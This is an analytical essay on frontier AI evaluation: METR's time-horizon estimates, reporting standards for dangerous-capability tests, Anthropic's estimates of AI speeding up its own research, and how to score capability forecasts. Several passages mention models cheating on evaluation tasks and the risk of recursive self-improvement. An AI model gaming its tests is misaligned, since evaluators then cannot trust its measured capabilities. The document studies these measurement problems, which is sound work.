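Evaluators sometimes have to judge cases that their rules don't cover. In the 2024 protocol, METR judged that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe from autonomous action. The entire interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon lies above one hour, yet METR considered that model low-risk. These judgements are consistent because METR never claimed that a model above one hour was dangerous. But once models passed this cautious bound, evaluators needed other evidence and more judgement to call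 them safe.

A workable compromise is to decide before the test how to handle foreseeable problems, publish the result under that rule, and explain any departure from it. METR largely did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing the standard estimate alongside the two alternatives. Changes to the test itself need similar care. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier, so readers could see how much the new method changed the results.

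### What an outsider needs to reconstruct an adjustment

To check an adjustment, an outsider needs to know the original result, the reason for changing it and how a different choice would have affected it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that covers much of this. The standard has 28 criteria for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it, and the information must appear in the report itself.

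Several reporting criteria are directly relevant to score adjustments. Developers should state the exact model version they tested, which safeguards were active and how they tried to elicit the model's abilities. They should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty and the results under alternative conditions. If people graded the answers, developers should report how well the graders agreed. If a language model graded them, developers should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.

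Other criteria make it harder for developers to move a threshold unnoticed. Developers should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score is only some evidence of that ability, so more testing is needed. Developers should also report what would prove their conclusions wrong, any notable disagreement about the results, and how much time they allowed for interpreting them before deployment.

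For comparison arguments, evaluators following the same approach would name the rival models beforehand and fix how large a lead would count as material. For cheating, OpenAI's playbook adds a useful requirement that evaluators explain how confirmed cases affected the scoring. Ideally, a report would also list how many runs reviewers changed at each level of difficulty, since a few changes to the longest tasks can matter more than many changes to short ones. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the estimates under all three treatments but not the number of cheating runs, so readers can see how much the treatment matters but can't redo the calculation from the post alone.

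McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, provided they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while running a poor test or drawing the wrong conclusion from a good one, though readers would have the information to notice.

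## Estimating how far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic has scored work records against a rubric, tracked a benchmark index and polled its staff to estimate how much its models speed up AI research. In autumn 2026 it also let METR examine the evidence and reach its own judgement. The resulting figures range from well under 2 to about 12, mostly because they measure different things.

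### Why the pace of research has a threshold

Evaluators worry that faster AI research, though not directly harmful, could lead to a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the danger as the sudden emergence of extreme and risky capabilities. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round would also leave less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on the next one. Faster research could also bring benefits sooner, so a lot depends on whether safety research keeps pace. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's CSET, extreme versions of the loop may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

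Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore has a threshold for this capability. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic crosses the threshold when help from AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Before then, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

This is an uplift threshold where the people being helped are the developer's own staff. Testing it directly would require a second Anthropic with the same people and computers but without Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up development inside a company. The estimate therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, most of which only Anthropic has.

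### The Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an Automation Index based on records of its internal work. Claude rated the work on Epoch AI's automation scale, where AL4 means AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26 per cent of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

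One problem is that Claude was rating work done by Claude. Language-model judges sometimes favour models from their own family, as one did in the FUSE study. Claude might also credit itself with a decision that a researcher made in an unrecorded conversation.

A constant error of this kind can't explain the rise, however. If Claude wrongly rated a fixed share of all other work as AL4, that share could not be above 1 per cent, or the February figure would have been higher. To explain the rise, the error would have to grow, which could happen if the share of AL3 work grew. Suppose Claude wrongly gives an AL4 rating to 15 per cent of the work that belongs at AL3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. If AL3 work made up 5 per cent of the total in February and 50 per cent in August, the false AL4 ratings would rise from 0.75 to 7.5 per cent of the total. With these invented figures,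 more than a quarter of the August result would be an error, but most of the increase would be real.

The best check would be for people who know the projects to rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. The two sets of ratings would need to be compared on levels as well as ranking, because the headline figure depends on the single boundary between AL3 and AL4.

The result also depends on how the records are weighted. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 would each take a person half a day and the other 74 would each take two days, AI leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only 8 per cent of the working time. Weighting by importance could raise or lower the figure, and someone would have to judge which work is important.

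Even a perfectly rated 26 per cent would not tell us how much faster research goes. If AI did a fraction f of the old workload k times as fast and everything else took as long as before, the speed-up would be

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

With f at 0.26, the estimated speed-up is at most 1.35, even if Claude's share takes no time. The real speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still lead, or smaller, if much of Claude's work is extra. One Anthropic researcher, quoted by Rodriguez, told METR that good directions emerge because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If nine of those ten experiments would never have happened without Claude, they add to the AI-led share without saving anyone time, though they still have some value if the tenth works.

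### What the staff reported

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR did so because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not a gain for the whole company.

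There is good reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers, software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them faster. The trial is now out of date, because METR (2026) has since found signs that newer tools speed developers up and no longer considers the original trial method reliable. It is still more useful as evidence that developers can misjudge their own speedup than as evidence of how current tools affect them.

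Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. Value may rise less than speed because the extra analyses people finish are less useful.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, without AI. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely, and a literal twelvefold gain would be even harder to believe.

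The speed-up is smaller still for the company as a whole than for one employee. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The effect is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, and labour is one input to better algorithms, along with computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

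The same reasoning can turn a twelvefold gain into a modest overall speed-up. Suppose employees had in mind only the half of their work that AI suits best. Their total output then rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or 1.85. If algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, because experiments still need computers, it speeds up by a factor of 1.36. If algorithms account for 70 per cent of progress and nothing else changes, the overall speed-up is 0.7 × 1.36 + 0.3, or 1.25. If the twelvefold gain applied to all their work, the overall speed-up would be 2.7. We can't tell from the polls which estimate is closer.

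Counting code avoids the problems of memory and flattery but introduces others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same function, the eightfold increase should be counted as fourfold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

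### The growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark index

The fourth piece of evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the AECI of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

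In its simplest form, an estimate like this fits one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it. If b is the earlier slope, in points per year, and c is the change in slope, then

acceleration = (b + c) / b.

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in a year, the acceleration is 1.9. Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If 5 of the 19 points came from such a jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year and the acceleration would be 1.4, the figure Ord arrives at.

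The denominator is uncertain too. METR concedes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate was 12 points a year, the same 19 points are a speedup of only 1.6 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other developers. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, although most of METR's variations came out near 2.

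New data have pushed the figure up. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that finished training between July and October and that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, observes that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the trend. The unreleased models make that argument harder to sustain, but outsiders cannot check their scores.

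A ratio of growth rates also depends on a point representing the same amount of progress at the top of the index, where hard benchmarks are scarce, as it does lower down. If a point represents less progress at the top, steady progress will look like acceleration, and if it represents more, real acceleration will look steady.

The four measures therefore cover four different quantities.

| Measure | Result | What it counts | What could raise it without faster progress |
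|---|---|---|---|
| Automation Index | 26% of work in August | Work that Claude leads under supervision | Extra work that nobody would otherwise have done |
| Slack polls | About 12 times | Employees' impressions of their own output | Answering only for tasks that suit AI |
| Merged code | 8 times | The amount of code | Longer code for the same function |
| AECI growth | 1.9 times | Benchmark gains from any cause | A slow earlier period, or tuning to the tests |

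Only the last one measures the pace of progress, and it doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI. The other three concern AI's part in the work but not how much faster the models improve. No available formula combines the four, so someone has to do it.

### METR's assessment

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, surveys by team, counts of merged code and internal documents on autonomous research. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

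METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Each further improvement in AI tends to be harder than the last, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large acceleration would require some other input to grow very fast. After seeing the internal evidence, most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that the team still disagreed somewhat.

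If we treat METR's judgement as an adjustment to the AECI figure, it barely changed the central estimate, from 1.9 to about 2, but widened the range from 1.5–2.8 to roughly 1.3–3. The wider range seems right, because the statistical interval covers the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing or that the earlier period was abnormal. However, METR based its range on what would surprise its staff and didn't give a probability for it.

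The close match between 1.9 and 2 may be partly confirmation, but it may also be anchoring, since METR's staff worked with the AECI throughout. Rodriguez cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact. If he is right, METR's judgement depends less on the index than it appears to, but readers can't confirm this.

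METR relied much more on judgement to estimate what caused the acceleration. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a figure it reached partly by ruling out other causes. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But according to Rodriguez, these can't explain why it has lasted.

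The timing also fits, because the slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. This is suggestive, but it is a single observation from one company, and a lot else happened at Anthropic that autumn. Employees told METR that Claude speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with early signs of work it does entirely by itself. It is therefore at least plausible that AI sped up research without being able to replace a researcher.

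METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

METR says the estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

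### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) published a review in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of the case rested on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it can do all of the research itself.

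The small sample was a serious limitation by itself. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17 per cent of the staff could disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. This weakened the argument that the risk was low but was not evidence that the risk was high, and METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on the basis of other evidence.

In its next Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic described a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

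The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

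The phrase "less than two" conveys little about the chance that the true figure was above 2. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was proportionally about as wide as METR's later interval for the AECI, that chance would be a little under half. Even if Anthropic's doubts about the estimate justified lowering it to, say, 30 per cent, that would still be a large probability for a threshold meant to trigger stronger precautions.

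In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is supposed to be crossed before the risk is high. But the threshold gives warning only if somebody announces the crossing, and METR criticised what was announced. It said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

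Part of the dispute may come from the meaning of "a factor of 2". It could mean that progress is twice as fast as it used to be, or twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's August claim in the second way, while the AECI growth rate measures the first.

The two questions have different answers under METR's central figures. If progress is now 2 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI has therefore sped it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or 1.67. With the same share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before AI alone had doubled it. This calculation assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period. It gave some, so 1.67 is probably somewhat too low. Still, the threshold needs a more exact definition, because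 a company can be over or under it depending on which comparison is used.

In a comment that thezvi quotes, however, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic did not contest the main findings. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, its position relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new security measures.

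Anthropic may since have settled whether it has crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company said it had, in its latest filing for a planned sale of shares to the public, given the current pace and what it expects from its next models. By her account, Anthropic did not commit to any particular response and said only that it was evaluating the implications. Because Anthropic based this statement partly on expected models, and the August finding was about the models of July, the statement does not show that the August report was wrong when Anthropic published it.

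### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

As a result, outsiders can see the estimate that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but not most of the reasoning behind it. They also can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters more for what happens next than the current pace does. KSL adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the hidden evidence together.

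McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The safety concern is serious, because a list of what speeds up AI research most would help anyone who wants to speed it up. But both reasons favour the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how many of them safety alone would have justified.

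A reader can test some of the assessment with public data. Rodriguez mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and ended up convinced by it. Public data can show whether benchmark scores are rising faster, but not why. CSET notes that to learn the cause, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

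## Comparing estimates with capability measured later

The last of the four steps is to compare an estimate with the capability measured later. Nobody can do this properly for Anthropic's research speed-up, but time horizons are easier to check because forecasters publish estimates within days of a model's release, and METR often publishes a measurement some weeks later.

### What a fair check needs

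A forecaster has to record the estimate before anyone knows the result. An ordinary web page is weak evidence of when an estimate was made, because its author can edit it later. Donahue's forecast for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026 but discusses a model that Meta released on 8 April, so the page must have been edited after its stated date. The edit hardly matters here, because METR didn't publish its result until 8 May. But *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gave its lower estimate of 33.8 hours after METR's result was published, so that estimate can't be counted as a forecast.

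Someone other than the forecaster should later measure the capability, ideally under rules fixed in advance. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Anyone who chose the scoring rule after reading the forecasts could have made almost any of them look right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of this kind. In August 2025, an organisation called Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with molecular biology. It wanted forecasts of the result before the trial ended, and the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Active Site also wanted respondents to commit in advance to how each possible result would change their estimates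 of biological risk, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

A check also needs a scoring rule. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, a suitable one is the error in doublings:

error = log₂(measured value / forecast).

If a forecaster predicts a time horizon of 3 hours and METR measures 6, the error is +1, meaning the forecast was one doubling too low. If METR measures an hour and a half, the error is −1. Errors in hours would be misleading, because missing by three hours matters much more for a one-hour horizon than for a forty-hour one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, so an error of one doubling corresponds to about four months of progress.

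Probabilities need a different rule. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. If evaluators give a 40 per cent chance that a model can complete the network intrusion, they score 0.36 if it succeeds and 0.16 if it fails. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Honest estimates score best on average. If the true chance is 40 per cent, saying so gives an expected score of 0.24, while a falsely reassuring 20 per cent gives 0.28. A single score shows very little, because a careless forecaster who said 90 per cent would beat a careful one who said 40 per cent whenever the model happened to succeed.

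### Three forecasts from the Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Mordi, writing for the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used its index to predict time horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro. METR then estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, in an announcement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. Epoch AI's forecast for Opus 4.5 was therefore about 0.9 doublings too low.

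Epoch AI may not have made its forecast for Opus 4.5 before METR published the model's result on 19 December 2025. The same set of forecasts covers GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December, so the Opus 4.5 forecast came before the result only if Epoch AI made it during those eight days. The other two forecasts more likely came before the results, because METR did not publish those until February.

The forecast of 156 minutes for Opus 4.5 was off by 0.9 doublings, which is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's original estimate. METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a span of 3.5 doublings, and included the forecast. At Epoch AI's rate of five points per doubling, the error was also only about 4.5 points on the index. METR has since narrowed the interval, and the forecast is now just below its lower end of 161 minutes.

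The forecast ranking was worse than the individual errors suggest. Epoch AI's forecasts put Gemini 3 Pro first and Opus 4.5 last. METR's results, as listed by Donahue, put GPT-5.2 first at 5.9 hours, then Opus 4.5 at 4.9 and Gemini 3 Pro at 3.7. All three models came out within a month of each other, so the forecasts could not gain accuracy just from newer models being better. The index failed to separate models of similar general ability by their skill at long software tasks.

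These errors are much larger than those from a check within existing data. Donahue removed each of the 14 recent models in turn, fitted a line to the rest and predicted the missing one. The median error was 9 per cent, or about 0.12 doublings, while the average size of Epoch AI's three errors was 0.68 doublings. Some of the gap arises because Donahue's data and index differ from Epoch AI's. But most of the models Donahue removed also had both weaker and stronger neighbours in the data, which makes them easy to predict, while a new model often has no stronger neighbour. For Opus 4.6, the strongest of the 14, Donahue's regression gives about 9 hours, while the measured value was 12, an error of 0.4 doublings.

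### Claude Opus 4.6 and a result that moved

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. Before METR published its results, a forecaster polled his Twitter followers and interpolated their answers. The mean estimate was 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

He also built a statistical model, which Donahue cites as related work. He extended Epoch AI's index with four newer benchmarks and fitted time horizons to the results for eight AI models. The statistical model's estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex was in line with the crowd's, but its estimate for Opus 4.6 was far higher, mainly because of an excellent score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. He distrusted this because Anthropic had published that score but none on SWE-bench Pro, a hard coding benchmark. He expected both AI models to do somewhat worse than the statistical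 model implied and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

On 20 February METR published a task time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from six to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reports. The figure for GPT-5.3 Codex was 6.5 hours, according to the *AGI Progress Journal* (2026). Less than two weeks later METR found an error in its method and lowered the two figures to 12.0 and 5.8 hours.

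METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the error. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The software unintentionally penalised steep curves, so every curve was slightly too flat. A very capable model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so its curve crosses 50 per cent near the edge of the data, and flattening it moves the crossing towards longer tasks. Correcting the error reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent.

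In the following table, all errors use the corrected results, and a plus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Model | Predicted | METR, corrected | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | +0.91 |
| Epoch AI's index | GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | +0.75 |
| Epoch AI's index | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | −0.39 |
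| Twitter poll | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 12.0 hours | +0.60 |
| Twitter poll | GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.7 hours | 5.8 hours | −0.58 |
| The forecaster's guess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours | +0.46 |
| The forecaster's guess | GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours | −0.50 |

The crowd underestimated Opus 4.6 and overestimated GPT-5.3 Codex by similar amounts, so its two errors almost cancel. It judged the general level of capability in early 2026 well but expected the two models to be about equal, with GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead. METR found that Opus 4.6 could handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5.3 Codex could. METR's correction reduced the crowd's error on Opus 4.6 from 0.88 doublings to 0.60 but raised its error on GPT-5.3 Codex from 0.42 to 0.58.

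Even the corrected result is an unreliable standard for judging the estimates. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the crowd's estimate of 7.9 hours slightly too high. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them are legitimate, so the drop probably comes from having few long tasks. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on its real performance, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to stay flat to account for failures on easy tasks.

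The human working times are uncertain too. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's current set, and the other times are estimates. METR calculates that 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30 per cent, although METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. A 30 per cent cut would bring Opus 4.6's horizon to 8.4 hours, close to the forecaster's guess. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by a main author of the original work, warns that many people overstate how precise these figures are.

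### What a lower bound can refute

METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, because very few tasks in its set would take a person more than 16 hours and the longest would take 30.

A lower bound on measured capability can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Donahue's cubic curve predicted 7.7 hours, which was too low by at least one doubling. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours by starting from Opus 4.6 and adding the apparent jump in capability. METR's result is a lower bound that is as compatible with 87 hours as with 17. When only lower bounds are available, forecasters can avoid being proved wrong by guessing high.

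METR also measured the 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds four times out of five, at 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's tasks can measure a horizon of this length much better, and the result is a real test of the forecasts that included an 80 per cent horizon.

| Forecast for Mythos Preview | 50% horizon | Compared with "at least 16 hours" | 80% horizon | Error in doublings, 80% horizon |
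|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue, cubic curve, all models | 7.7 hours | At least 1.1 doublings too low | None | |
| Donahue, median of six single benchmarks | 10.5 hours | At least 0.6 doublings too low | None | |
| Donahue, straight line, recent models | 16.4 hours | Compatible | 2.7 hours | +0.2 |
| Donahue, quadratic curve, recent models | 16.1 hours | Compatible | 1.4 hours | +1.1 |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | 40.3 hours | Compatible | 5.5 hours | −0.8 |
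| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 87 hours | Compatible | None | |

Donahue's straight line and quadratic curve agreed on the 50 per cent horizon, so measuring it could not have shown which was more accurate. Their forecasts for the 80 per cent horizon differed by a factor of two, and the straight line's was much closer to the measured value.

The 80 per cent result also gives a rough idea of where the 50 per cent horizon might be. In METR's formula,

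50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the model's curve. The multiplier was 5.3 for GPT-5.2 and 10.3 for Opus 4.6. Applied to 3.1 hours, these give about 16 and 32 hours. Without knowing the steepness for Mythos Preview, an evaluator could therefore defend either Donahue's forecast or one twice as high.

The comparison is also imperfect because METR tested an early version of the model from February or March, while the forecasts used benchmark scores for the version that Anthropic announced on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* mentions an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute that found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cyber tests. If the later version was also better at software, the forecast of 5.5 hours may have been closer than it looks, and Donahue's 2.7 hours may have been further off.

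### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk also collected forecasts of when AI would reach particular capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. The study ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a report carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

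The experts and superforecasters expected such capabilities to take until 2030. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that it already matched a group of top-performing virologists. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that the model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The model did better than 94 per cent of those experts.

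The models available during the survey were probably already fairly close to the target, because two months leave little time for progress. Much of the almost five-year error therefore came from misjudging what models could already do. The panel had been chosen for other kinds of knowledge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 59 per cent of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the superforecasters were invited for their performance in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Recent results from similar tests might have improved their forecasts more than better reasoning about the future would have.

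The study's better-known forecast is that more capable AI would raise the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. This forecast is much harder to check. Matching the virologists was one of the conditions for the higher figure, so the higher figure now applies, at least without new safeguards. But a year without such an epidemic is 98.5 per cent likely if the risk is 1.5 per cent and 99.7 per cent likely if it is 0.3 per cent. It would take about 190 years without one for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Evaluators can realistically score only the intermediate steps of such an estimate, such as the date at which a model passes a test or the amount of help it gives a novice.

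A later forecast was directly about time horizons. gentic.news' *Superforecasters predicted 3-4h AI* (2026) reports that in early May 2026 a group of superforecasters, apparently from a panel run by the same institute, expected the longest 80 per cent horizon to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. The article presents this forecast as badly wrong because Mythos Preview reached that range the same month. But METR, which added the model to its chart on 8 May, had tested a version from February or March, so the capability existed before the forecast.

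The forecast could still be right, because the superforecasters were predicting the record at the end of December, and 3 hours 6 minutes is near the bottom of their range. The forecast will turn out too low only if METR measures a model above 4 hours before then. However, the superforecasters were clearly wrong about how soon the range would be reached.

Ajeya Cotra of METR reconsidered her forecast even sooner. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-term trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. After METR's February result for Opus 4.6, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The new model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some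 of the time, and she now expected a true horizon of more than 100 hours by December. Her revision is also a forecast, so it can't show whether the first was right. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is compatible with both forecasts.

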